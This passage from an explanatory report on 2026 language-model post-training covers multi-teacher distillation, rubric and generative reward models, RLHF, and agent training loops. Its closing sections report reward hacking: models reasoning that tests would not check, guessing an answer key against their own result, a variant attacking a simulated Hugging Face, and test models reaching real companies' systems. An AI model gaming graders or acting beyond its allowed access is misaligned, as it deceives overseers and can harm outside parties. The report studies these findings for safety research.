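| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 172.7% |
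| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88.1% |
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 86.4% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67.0% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 92.5 | 88.6 | 51.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming puzzles) | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 32.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 16.9% |

The highest percentage, on Terminal Bench, is less impressive than it looks because the teacher there led by only 5.5 points. NVIDIA thinks the student also benefited from another specialist, trained on office work, since much of its advantage was in data-science tasks. Overall, though, the student recovered most of the gap on tasks that involve tools and many steps, and much less on self-contained questions that need hard reasoning.

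NVIDIA explains that MOPD gives feedback only on what the student writes. If the student sometimes does the right thing, such as searching again before answering, the teacher can make it do so more often. But the reasoning specialist had learned from a large collection of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had never seen. The student rarely began similar reasoning on its own, so the teacher had few chances to encourage it.

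That bears on the first of the five tests, whether post-training steers existing skills or supplies new ones. According to NVIDIA, the merging stage mostly steers existing skills. A specialist's new skills tend to come from imitation, and MOPD has trouble passing them on.

NVIDIA also found that specialists from very different training pipelines merge poorly. Its teams had developed the student and the teachers in parallel, and many of the teachers had their own SFT data, so the models had learned to reason in different styles. A student's partial answer could therefore be very different from what the teacher judging it would have produced. Letting teams work separately is one of the design's attractions, but it also caused this problem, which was the design's main fault.

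The remedy was a warm-up, in which the student briefly imitated data from the teachers' own training before MOPD began. The student scored 46.7 on GDPval with the warm-up and 35.3 without it, and 44.4 on BrowseComp with it and 33.0 without. Without the warm-up, the student would have recovered only about 31 per cent of the gap in office work and 10 per cent in web search. Much of the gain credited to MOPD in the table therefore depended on a small amount of SFT. The warm-up hardly mattered on Humanity's Last Exam.

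*Meet Students Where They Are* (November 2026) measured the mismatch directly. Its teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 61 per cent of the problems in five sets of competition mathematics when it started from scratch, 33 per cent when it had to continue from the first quarter of its student's answer, and 22 per cent when it had to continue from the first nine-tenths. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since the student may have made an error that leaves little room for repair. But if the teacher cannot finish an answer correctly, its guidance on the next token is doubtful.

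Extra training on students' unfinished answers raised the teacher's success rate from 29 to 50 per cent when it took over halfway through an answer. But its success rate when starting from scratch fell from 61 to 54 per cent.

By October NVIDIA had changed its procedure, and for Nemotron 3.5 Super it started most of the specialists from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as the student. Some scores still peaked within a few steps of MOPD and then declined, so NVIDIA put the areas that improved quickly in the first stage and gave the slower ones more weight in the second. It sent prompts that no specialist covered to a frozen copy of the student, so for those prompts the KL penalty in effect again served its original purpose of discouraging the model from drifting.

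In the second stage, NVIDIA also softened the target by blending 20 per cent teacher with 80 per cent student. In the two-token example, this would shrink the signal against the second token from −1.61 to −0.17. These changes improve the method but keep its basic outline.

### A new part or a new configuration?

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes MOPD as a one-line change to GRPO that replaces the group-based advantage with the teacher's log-ratio. Timbers, who was discussing with colleagues at Ai2 how to implement it, likewise said it takes only a few tweaks to an existing reinforcement learning system. On this view, MOPD replaces one component within an existing arrangement.

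The code is misleading about the arrangement, however, because the two steps take different inputs. Mixed reinforcement learning takes one model and a source of reward. MOPD takes a student and several other models, which somebody has to train first. The stages used to run in a line, but now they have to split into branches and join again. A developer can change the line of code in an afternoon, but the branches affect how it organises its data, computers and staff.

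The branches are older than MOPD, though. DeepSeek-V3.2 had six, merged through SFT and a mixed reinforcement learning run, and MAI-Thinking-1 has three, merged in much the same way. GLM-5 has no branches but uses on-policy distillation at the end of a single line of training. Since branching and on-policy distillation can each occur without the other, it seems best to count them as two changes. Training specialists in parallel and then merging them is a new configuration of post-training. MOPD is a new part that does the merging, and developers can replace it with another.

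Each branch still uses the older pipeline. DeepSeek trained every specialist with SFT and then GRPO, with settings close to those of its earlier work. Lambert said that a specialist's recipe would look something like R1's. In 2025 this sequence produced a finished model, but a year later it produced one of ten components. Murmann and Frenken's point about levels applies here. Developers still agree on pretraining followed by post-training, and on SFT followed by reinforcement learning within a specialist, but the layout between these two levels has changed.

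### Convergence or fashion?

MOPD spread quickly. Xiaomi's report appeared in January, DeepSeek's in April and NVIDIA's in June. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) places two more models, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, in the same family. Xiaomi used the method again for MiMo-V2.5, which also handles images.

Developers also began to introduce MOPD more briefly. In January, Xiaomi presented it as "A New Post-Training Paradigm" and argued for it at length. By November, *Micius-Flash* introduced it with little more than "Following SFT, we apply MOPD" and a citation. Researchers had meanwhile begun to refine the details. *Nash-MOPD* (2026), for example, proposes a better way to balance the teachers against one another. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this method took half as many updates to exceed the final mathematics and coding scores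 achieved with a fixed weighting of the teachers. These changes are what one would expect if MOPD were becoming part of a normal design.

DeepSeek also presented its own change as modest. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the pipeline "largely mirrored that of DeepSeek-V3.2", although distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed reinforcement learning stage. The apparent conflict with Lambert's view that recipes changed more in one year than in the previous three comes from different baselines. DeepSeek compared a model with its predecessor of four months earlier, which already had specialists, while Lambert compared the sequences of 2025 and 2026 with those of 2022 to 2024.

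Lambert counts up to four standard recipes since 2022. InstructGPT's is the first, Llama 3 and Tülu 3 share the second (which he would be willing to merge with the first), R1's is the third and MiMo-V2-Flash's is the fourth. The last two arrived within about a year of each other. Such frequent change is unexpected in a configuration that engineers supposedly take as given, and it counts heavily against the second test at the level of stage order. Yet Lambert expects the present shape to last on the order of years, because a working recipe is fairly stable under small changes and hard to rebuild from scratch. His view is therefore better evidence that recipes have changed rapidly than that they will continue to.

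It is unclear whether MOPD spread on merit. Discussing the decline of the traditional RLHF stage, Timbers suspects that fashion explains some changes in recipes better than careful trials do, and that suspicion is fair here too. If developers had converged on merit, we would expect several of them to have tried the main alternatives at full scale and rejected them. DeepSeek says it switched because mixed training and directly merging model weights often cause losses, but it gives no side-by-side figures with that explanation. NVIDIA names an obvious alternative, having the specialists write SFT data for the student first, but says it lacked the time and resources to evaluate it systematically.

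*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison, though it used small models. It tested SFT, variants of MOPD and other methods. When the teachers were specialist versions of the student itself, all the methods recovered nearly the same share of the teachers' skill, within 3.5 percentage points on one mix of tasks and 4.6 on another. MOPD preserved other abilities slightly better, by 1.1 points on average. With larger teachers (8 billion parameters to the student's 1.7 billion), SFT passed on more of the specialist skill but damaged other abilities more.

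Those results make both MOPD, for a developer that cares about side effects, and Microsoft's use of SFT look reasonable. They don't explain why so many developers picked MOPD within months. Convenience can also help make a design normal, and it is probably part of the reason here. MOPD runs on software that these companies already had for reinforcement learning, and it lets them add a specialist without redesigning everything else.

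The older arrangement also remains in use, even at NVIDIA, which helped spread the new one. NVIDIA used six specialists and two stages of MOPD for the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super, but only SFT and RLVR for the 30-billion-parameter Lightning, which it described in the same report.

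## Do human and AI preferences still steer the training?

A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot judge whether a condolence letter is tactful or a business plan is sensible. For such judgments, the training recipes of 2022 to 2024 relied on comparisons by people or by an AI, usually through a reward model that learned to give each answer a single score. DeepSeek has stopped using these single-score models. For hard-to-check tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* describes using training data that includes rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) and a generative reward model (a language model that reasons in text before judging an answer).

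The model being trained also acts as the judge, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve its answers and its judging together. The company says that it needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't give a number or explain what the annotators did. Meta had collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2.

A separate reward model goes out of date as the language model's answers change. A language model that judges its own answers should have less trouble keeping up, because its judging is trained alongside its writing. But if it has learned something false, it may put the error in an answer and then miss it when judging. DeepSeek calls this self-scoring "highly robust" but gives no comparison with a separate judge to support the claim.

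### Reward models that reason

A generative reward model usually receives a request and two answers, writes a critique, and then names the better answer. Older reward models, based on the Bradley-Terry rule, output only a number, so nobody can see why one answer scored higher.

Developers can train a judge of this kind with RLVR, the same method they use for mathematics, by treating a recorded preference as the answer key. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Each training example has a label that marks the preferred answer. The judge writes several critiques of the same pair of answers, and each critique gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then makes the successful critiques more probable. As in other uses of RLVR, a careless critique that happens to reach the right verdict gets the same reward as a careful one.

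Judges also show the see-saw effect that led Xiaomi to use specialists. Su and colleagues built a judge from a model with 7 billion parameters. Adding training on mathematics raised its accuracy on mathematics from 86.6 to 96.4 per cent but lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9 to 68.9 per cent. Within a year of Xiaomi's report, they applied its arrangement to the reward model, training separate judges for mathematics, code and safety and merging them with MOPD. The merged judge's average accuracy was roughly 5 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of a judge trained on everything at once.

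NVIDIA adopted generative reward models in 2025. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies which found that these models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. NVIDIA made its reward model by training Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, partly on human preferences. These included a public collection of votes by Chatbot Arena users and NVIDIA's own dataset. For that dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025) had people annotate over 40,000 examples, including questions on science and code and conversations in several languages.

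Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, but this judge compares two at a time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gets those scores by comparing every pair of answers to a prompt and combining the results. The computation required grows quickly, since 16 answers make 120 pairs and the judge writes out its reasoning for each one. NVIDIA also adjusts the rewards for length and adds a bonus for answers that are good and concise. These corrections suggest that even a judge that reasons can overrate long answers.

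### From a rubric to a reward

With a rubric, the developer sets out what a good answer must contain before the model writes anything. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the simplest way to turn one into a number:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets / sum of all the weights

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. A language model decided whether the answer met each criterion.

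Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5 °C, and the model writes three answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help at once | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Explains that a fever at this age can mean a serious infection | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Explains how to measure the temperature accurately | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
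| Avoids advising the parent to give medicine and wait | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward (weights met, divided by 2.9) | | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, which is 0.51. The advantages are about +0.88 for A, +0.52 for B and −1.40 for C. Training therefore makes B more probable, although B never tells the parent to get help. A larger weight on the first criterion would fix this case, but somebody would have to notice the problem first.

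Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle for such reasons. In their other version, the judge reads the whole rubric, with each criterion marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat a missing essential point as decisive. This version did better overall, but makes it harder to tell how the judge reached its rating.

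RLVR is a special case of the formula in which the rubric has one criterion, such as "the final answer is 42", and a program checks it and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Rubrics can also supplement the program's check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize unsound steps in a mathematical solution even when the final answer is right. It also cites work in which a mixture of checkable problems and rubric-graded questions gave better results than either alone.

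### How much do rubrics help?

The most useful experiment by Gunjal and colleagues varied the information given to the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In every row except the first, the model learned from a judge's ratings through GRPO.

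| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no judge | 20.4 |
| Judge sees only the question and the answer | 23.9 |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge sees an AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Judge sees an AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Judge sees a rubric written by people | 34.8 |

The second row is close to the direct-RLAIF of Lee and colleagues. Over that baseline, a rubric alone added 8.1 points, a reference answer alone 7.8, and a rubric based on a reference answer 12.0. A good part of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a rubric or a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the judge with a reference answer, but the gap in the table is only 0.3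 points.

Rubrics written by people did no better than those an AI wrote from a reference answer. People can therefore influence the training without writing rubrics or comparing answers, as long as an expert supplies good reference answers. Using the same criteria for every prompt, such as whether the answer is concise and correct, gave worse results because those criteria missed what mattered in each case.

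HealthBench favours rubric training because it also grades answers against a rubric. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and graded the main tests, so a model that learned its quirks would have had an advantage. Some of the benefit carried over to GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Rubric training beat training on plain ratings by up to 7 per cent in relative terms on GPQA, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

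The experiment also did not test rubrics against a reward model trained on comparisons, though Gunjal and colleagues criticise such models for rewarding superficial features like length and formatting. The same judge did better with a rubric than without one, which is enough to explain why a developer who already used AI judges would add rubrics.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) calls reinforcement learning with checkable or rubric-graded rewards "a standard stage of post-training". It describes training NVIDIA's model, without SFT or a KL penalty, separately on five collections of tasks that experts built for the company Surge AI. In one run on real software problems, the model's score on a test of such problems rose from 86.9 to 92.1 per cent. People still did a great deal of work, but they built tasks and ways of grading them, whereas InstructGPT's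 contractors ranked finished answers.

### NVIDIA's case for keeping RLHF

NVIDIA relied on preferences more in early 2026 than it had a few months before. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it had used a generative reward model in a separate RLHF stage. For the next model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes using the reward model throughout the main reinforcement learning as well, before a final RLHF stage.

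That main stage covered 21 kinds of task, including mathematics, code, puzzles, safety and ordinary chat. A second stage trained the model to repair real software. RLHF came last and was meant to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. NVIDIA trained the judge on HelpSteer3, the Chatbot Arena votes and some newly collected human preferences.

Developers can also put a principle in this judge's prompt, such as "the information is accurate" or "the code is readable", and the judge then compares the answers on that basis. NVIDIA used principles to control what the model says about its own identity and about safety. Developers can't steer a Bradley-Terry model this way, because its standards are fixed once training ends.

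Timbers told Interconnects that NVIDIA saw "pretty massive gains" from the RLHF stage, and took this as a sign that developers had neglected preference training. *Nemotron 3 Super* gives the finished model's scores but none from just before RLHF, so readers cannot tell how much the stage added. The finished model trailed two other models on Arena-Hard-V2, where an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests. It scored 73.9, against 75.2 for a Qwen model of similar size and 90.3 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. RLHF may still have helped a great deal, since the model could have started from a much lower score.

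The 25-point rise in R1's AlpacaEval score during its last training stage is better evidence that preferences still steer the training. But that stage combined learned preferences with more reinforcement learning on reasoning, so preferences may not account for the whole rise.

NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, a guide to repeating the training with open data, sets the KL penalty to zero for the main stage and for software repair, but to 0.0001 for RLHF. Programs or tests do most of the grading in the first two, while a learned judge does it in RLHF. This is what one would expect if the main purpose of the penalty is to stop a model from exploiting a learned reward. However, the RLHF value is only a tenth of the one in R1, so it can do little to limit how far the model changes.

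A stage's name shows less clearly than its settings which rewards it used. In the stage NVIDIA calls "RL from Verifiable Rewards", some scores came from the preference judge and others from rubrics. The RLHF stage included a check that the model had called a software tool correctly, according to NVIDIA's *RLHF (Stage 3)*. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* guide also lists a length penalty in that stage to make the model less wordy. Counting recipes that list "RLHF" would therefore miss some uses of preferences and include some rewards unrelated to them.

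NVIDIA kept the practice in later models. The guide to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists RLHF, RLVR and MOPD as the main methods in its post-training. In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) described an RLHF stage that reused Ultra's judge and came before training on tasks with tools. NVIDIA had previously put RLHF at the end of the sequence.

Preference training can also undo earlier gains. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA tried running RLHF on responses both with and without written reasoning. This slightly improved some benchmark scores, but it hurt instruction following so much that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* says the earlier gains from RLVR could not be fully recovered. NVIDIA therefore ran RLHF only with reasoning, a change from the first Nemotron-Cascade. DeepSeek had kept R1's preference stage short for a related reason. Both companies had to balance the preference reward against skills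 that a program could measure.

### Preference training without anyone's preferences

Ai2 still used DPO for OLMo 3, its reasoning model of late 2025, but did so to improve reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that developers had mostly used preference training to align models with human values and tastes.

Ai2 had good answers from another model, but imitating them no longer helped, so it paired each one with a worse answer and trained on the contrast. Timbers explained in Interconnects that the better answers came from a larger model and the worse ones from a smaller model of the same family. The idea, called delta learning, is that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either of them is.

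DPO can work this way because its loss requires only two answers and a label, and the label can mark which answer came from the larger model instead of which one a person chose. If the larger model checks its arithmetic and the smaller one rarely does, training on the pairs encourages checking, even though nobody has said they prefer it. It also encourages any other habit that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks, useful or not.

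Timbers compared this to an image-generation technique that pushes a picture away from what a weaker or less-trained model would produce. Lambert found it remarkable how much a model can learn from such contrasts, including how to do better at mathematics and coding.

*Olmo 3* reports improvement across a wide range of benchmarks. A later study, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), tested what happens when all the answers come from a single pair of models, and had less success. In one experiment, an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters averaged 38.75 per cent on four benchmarks before training, and training lowered this by an average of 0.14 points across the different pairs. In another, single pairs raised the average by 0.55 points and a mixture of several pairs raised it by 0.79. These models were far smaller than OLMo 3, so the results don't contradict Ai2's,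 but they suggest that the method needs a well-chosen pair and a suitable model to train.

OLMo 3's DPO stage is preference-based in form only. It uses the same method and loss as DPO did in 2023, with a reference model, but no evaluator compares the answers, and the model being trained didn't write them. The operational principle requires judgements of the model's own answers, so this stage fits it less well than a rubric does.

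### Training on written principles

Another way to reduce the number of human comparisons is to write down what they are meant to express, as Anthropic did in 2022 with the 16 principles of Constitutional AI. The assistant first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers in light of a principle, and was then trained to imitate the revisions. In a later stage, an AI compared answers.

Anthropic later applied the method to personality. In the character training it described in June 2024, Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait such as curiosity, produced several answers to each message, and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings. People chose the traits and checked the effects, but did not compare the answers. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which explains the reasons for the behaviour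 it asks for. Anthropic says that Claude uses this document to create several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses written rules more directly. A model receives a safety policy with each prompt and reasons about how it applies before answering. OpenAI keeps the good examples, removes the policy from the prompt, and trains the model to imitate the reasoning and the answer, so the model has to learn the policy well enough to recall it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the answers are scored by a judge that can read the policy.

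NVIDIA adopted the first half of this method for *Nemotron 3 Super*. Small classifiers first sort each risky prompt by the kind of response it needs, such as offering a helpline, refusing with a short explanation, or answering only the harmless part of the request. A language model then writes brief reasoning about why the prompt is sensitive, followed by an answer of the chosen kind. A filter removes unsafe answers, and the rest go into the SFT data.

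No one compares two answers in that process. In the same recipe, though, NVIDIA used the main reinforcement learning to train the model to resist attempts to trick it and to avoid needless refusals, and gave the preference judge principles about safety. The safety training therefore used imitation, dedicated tasks and preferences, and it would be hard to tell which produced a particular refusal.

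Developers of the leading closed models have not published their training recipes, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight human comparisons carry in them. Lambert guesses in Interconnects that some human preference data is "still in the loop", that synthetic data has a much larger role, and that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which suggests that human feedback could still noticeably change a closed model.

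### A preference model in another form?

Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a middle ground between checkable answers and preferences. Rubrics are arguably something new. Preferences are relative, so a reward model trained on comparisons cannot show whether both answers are bad, whereas both can score near zero on a rubric. A rubric also exists before the answers do, so a developer can read it, correct it and ask an expert about it. Some criteria concern facts, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a drug, and these do not depend on what any evaluator likes.

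But someone has to choose the criteria and their weights. In the example of the feverish baby, the weights reflect a preference, stated in advance and in general terms, about how much an explanation matters compared with a warning. The judge that applies the rubric is also a trained model, which learned much of what counts as "clear" or "tactful" from human writing and its own post-training. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether their rubrics helped judges pick the answer that medical practitioners had approved over an altered version. If rubrics are judged by how well they agree with people's choices, they are at least partly models of those choices.

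One way to tell whether a reward depends on preferences is to ask whether it would change if evaluators' tastes changed and the facts stayed the same. The reward from a program that runs tests on code would not change, but the reward for a criterion such as "the letter sounds warm" would. By this standard, rubrics vary with their contents. A medical rubric may consist mostly of facts, while a rubric for fiction consists almost entirely of taste.

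Training with a constitution, at least as Anthropic has described it, is closer to preference-based training than deliberative alignment is. An AI ranks answers using the constitution, and its rankings train the model. The training therefore still uses a preferred answer and a rejected one, as it did when people made the comparisons. In deliberative alignment, much of the training is imitation, and the judge checks whether an answer follows a policy. That check still often requires a judgement on which reasonable evaluators could differ.

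Generative reward models are the easiest to classify. Those described by Su and colleagues learn from labels that mark the preferred answer, and NVIDIA's learn partly from human votes. They do the same job as the older reward models, and developers have substituted them within an otherwise familiar training stage, much as they replaced PPO with GRPO. DeepSeek's version is a bigger change because the judge is no longer a separate part that engineers can test, freeze or reuse, as NVIDIA did with Ultra's judge.

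In the narrow version of the principle, a learned model of evaluators' preferences supplies the reward. In that sense, preferences still steer training for open-ended work such as chat, writing and advice, though developers now express more of them as instructions to a judge and fewer as comparisons. Preferences have little to do with the reward for mathematics and much of software, which take up much of the reinforcement learning in developers' published recipes.

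## Do long-running agents fit the same pipeline?

A model can solve a competition problem in a single response, but to fix a bug in real software it has to open files, edit them, run the program and react to the results. Older training recipes are poorly suited to teaching an agent to work this way, because RLHF is designed for tasks that end with the model's first answer.

### What single-turn training assumes

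Lambert's textbook describes how RLHF simplifies ordinary reinforcement learning. The whole answer counts as a single action, however many tokens it has, and that action doesn't change the environment or affect the next prompt. Agents break or strain each of these assumptions.

| | Classic RLHF | Agent repairing software |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A prompt | A task description and a working copy of the software |
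| Actions | One answer | Many turns, each with reasoning and calls to tools |
| Surroundings | Stay the same | Change when the agent edits a file or runs a command |
| Score | One, right after the answer | Usually one, after the last of perhaps hundreds of turns |

The first three differences bring back the general form of reinforcement learning, in which the probability of a whole attempt is

P(attempt) = P(start) × Π [π(action | state) × P(next state | state, action)]

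Here π is the model in training, the state is the situation it acts in, and the product runs over the turns. Single-turn RLHF has no next state. For an agent, the last term depends on file systems, web servers and other programs whose behaviour nobody could write down as a formula.

The developer has to run attempts and record them, but doesn't need to predict how the surroundings will respond. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of the probability of each good attempt, which turns the product into a sum. Only the π terms in that sum depend on the parameters, so the others drop out of the calculation. In practice, the training software skips the text that tools returned and adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote.

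An algorithm such as GRPO can train long-running agents with little change to its formula. The harder problems are running their long attempts at a task and learning from a score that arrives late.

### One training loop for software repair

*SPROUT* (2026) formally defines a software task as a description and an initial environment. For example, if a date-handling library wrongly rejects 29 February, the description is a bug report and the environment is a copy of the library from before anyone fixed the fault. Public collections such as SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym supply tasks of this kind. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes training on a fixed set of 3,200 such tasks, chosen from projects that do not appear in SWE-bench, the source of its final test.

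The training software opens the copy in a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent can break things without harming anything outside. A program called a harness passes the agent's commands to the tools and returns the results. Some models first need a round of SFT to learn the harness's format. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Qwen3-8B went through this SFT round, but the newer Qwen3.5-9B started directly from its public release.

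In each turn of a rollout, the model writes some reasoning and then one or more tool calls, such as a search for the function that counts the days in February. The harness runs the calls and adds their output to the context, the text that the model can see. After every turn, the state consists of the current files and the context that the harness has kept. If the harness drops old text to save space, the context may no longer include any record of an edit that is still in the files.

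The rollout ends when the agent submits its repair or reaches a limit on turns. A verifier then runs tests on the result and, in the simplest case, returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. When tests are not enough to judge the result, a language model often grades it.

GRPO then compares several rollouts of the same task and gives every token in a passing rollout the same advantage, including tokens from any turns in which the agent read the wrong file.

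### Ninety-three minutes for one score

In a November lecture, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) showed Microsoft AI's measurements of a million rollouts from one day of a production training run.

| Type of task | Median duration (minutes) | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 | 1 |
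| Tool use | 12 | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 | 1 |
| Web research | 51 | 89 |
| Web development | 58 | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 | 249 |

A rollout can be long without being agentic, since competitive programming takes 34 minutes in a single turn. Software engineering averages roughly 22 seconds a turn, so its length comes from the number of turns. These figures describe one company, Microsoft AI, on one day. Lambert does not count it among the frontier developers, and he describes tasks at those developers that last from hours to days.

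GRPO cannot compute a group's average until every attempt in the group has finished. If the durations of eight software attempts were independent, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of all eight finishing within the median time. Developers can keep their processors busy by training on other attempts in the meantime, but a slow attempt may then come from a model version several updates old. GRPO's ratio between the new and old probabilities allows for small differences between versions, but not large ones.

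Failure also wastes more agent time. If a model can repair a fault one time in a hundred, there is a 92 per cent chance that all eight attempts fail and about twelve hours of agent work produce no training signal for GRPO. *When Every Rollout Fails* deals with this case by recording points every four turns and splicing stretches of behaviour into attempts at those points. *SPROUT* saves the intermediate states of an attempt so that the agent can go back to one and try a different continuation.

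*SWE-MILE* (2026) instead gives credit for milestones reached along the way. Attempts grew longer during training under every reward scheme it compared, mainly because difficult tasks got more retries, but they grew most when only the final outcome counted. All three methods change how training collects or scores attempts but keep the cycle of attempt, score and update.

Longer attempts are not always wasteful. After reinforcement learning, the agent in *SWE-Master* (2026) most often took 120 to 140 turns, while the version trained only by SFT tended to submit earlier. The agent spent most of the extra turns running tests and editing code. Longer attempts succeeded less often for both versions, but harder bugs take more turns, so this doesn't show that the extra work reduced success.

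*T1* (2026) describes a case that bears on the first of the five tests, whether training steers skills that a model already has. Two versions of an agent had to build an old release of POV-Ray, a graphics program, but the usual download site no longer had the file. The SFT version diagnosed the problem correctly and named the remedy in its closing report, yet it lost half its turns retrying the same site. After reinforcement learning, the agent switched to another site and passed every check in 65 turns. The two versions ran a similar number of commands. This looks like steering, because the SFT version knew the remedy but did not use it. However, it is a single, selected example, and the agent trained with reinforcement learning had more generous limits on turns and text.

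### Where the computing goes

InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2 per cent as much computing as its pretraining, which was evidence that post-training steered the pretrained model. That argument no longer works for frontier models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, estimates that pretraining fell from 67 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in the first quarter of 2024 to 7 per cent in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training rose from 5 to 55 per cent. Lambert reproduced the SemiAnalysis chart from the news site OfficeChai, and the figures for the later quarters are estimates.

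On these figures, the two companies now use almost eight times as much computing for post-training as for pretraining. The ratio for any one model may be different, because a developer can post-train the same base model repeatedly. SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove the company's gains for 18 months. Reusing the base model explains the ratio, but those gains give little support to the older view that most progress comes from pretraining.

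A smaller share can still be a larger amount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, so 7 per cent of the 2025 capacity would be more than 67 per cent of the 2023 capacity. Epoch AI also estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users, whereas SemiAnalysis's figures for late 2026 leave only 38 per cent for everything outside training. The two estimates cover different companies and dates, so they may both be right, but the shares are clearly rough.

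The model also learns very little from much of the computing used in agent training. A pass-or-fail score contains at most one bit of information, and a software rollout takes about an hour and a half to produce one, while pretraining gives feedback on every token. Lambert lists other demands on computing resources, including AI graders, the memory that long contexts need, and monitoring, which OpenAI says takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference being monitored. Heavy use of computing in post-training is therefore weak evidence that post-training supplies most of the skill, though it does remove the simplest reason for believing that pretraining does.

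### Agents that exploit their graders

An agent has more ways to get an undeserved score than a model that writes one answer, because it can act on the files and programs that the grader inspects. The developer may not notice for a long time. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) includes measurements from the training of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic used a classifier to find episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then acted against it. The classifier flagged 3.4 per cent of episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7 per cent midway and 2.0 per cent late. In 42.1 per cent of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check. In one, it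 acknowledged in its reasoning that restarting a program was technically a violation, but added that only the final files were graded. In another 15.5 per cent, the model guessed at the answer key. In one of these, it worked out the answer as 7 but gave 6 because it thought 6 was probably the answer in the key.

The "tests won't check" argument therefore appeared in about 1% of training episodes. The true rate of exploitation could be higher, because a classifier that detects stated arguments will miss cases where a model exploits a grader without stating one.

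Anthropic also tested whether such habits spread. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then gave the variant and eight production models a simulated security exercise with no honest solution. They could succeed only by attacking a simulated version of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The variant did so in 38 per cent of runs, and the production models never did. Anthropic deliberately made the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. The result is good evidence that flawed rewards can change what an agent does on tasks far from those it trained on. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the occasional flaws in ordinary training.

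### The cybersecurity-test incidents

The assessment mainly covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. Anthropic had disclosed three of them on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and found the fourth in August. All four happened during tests, not training. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

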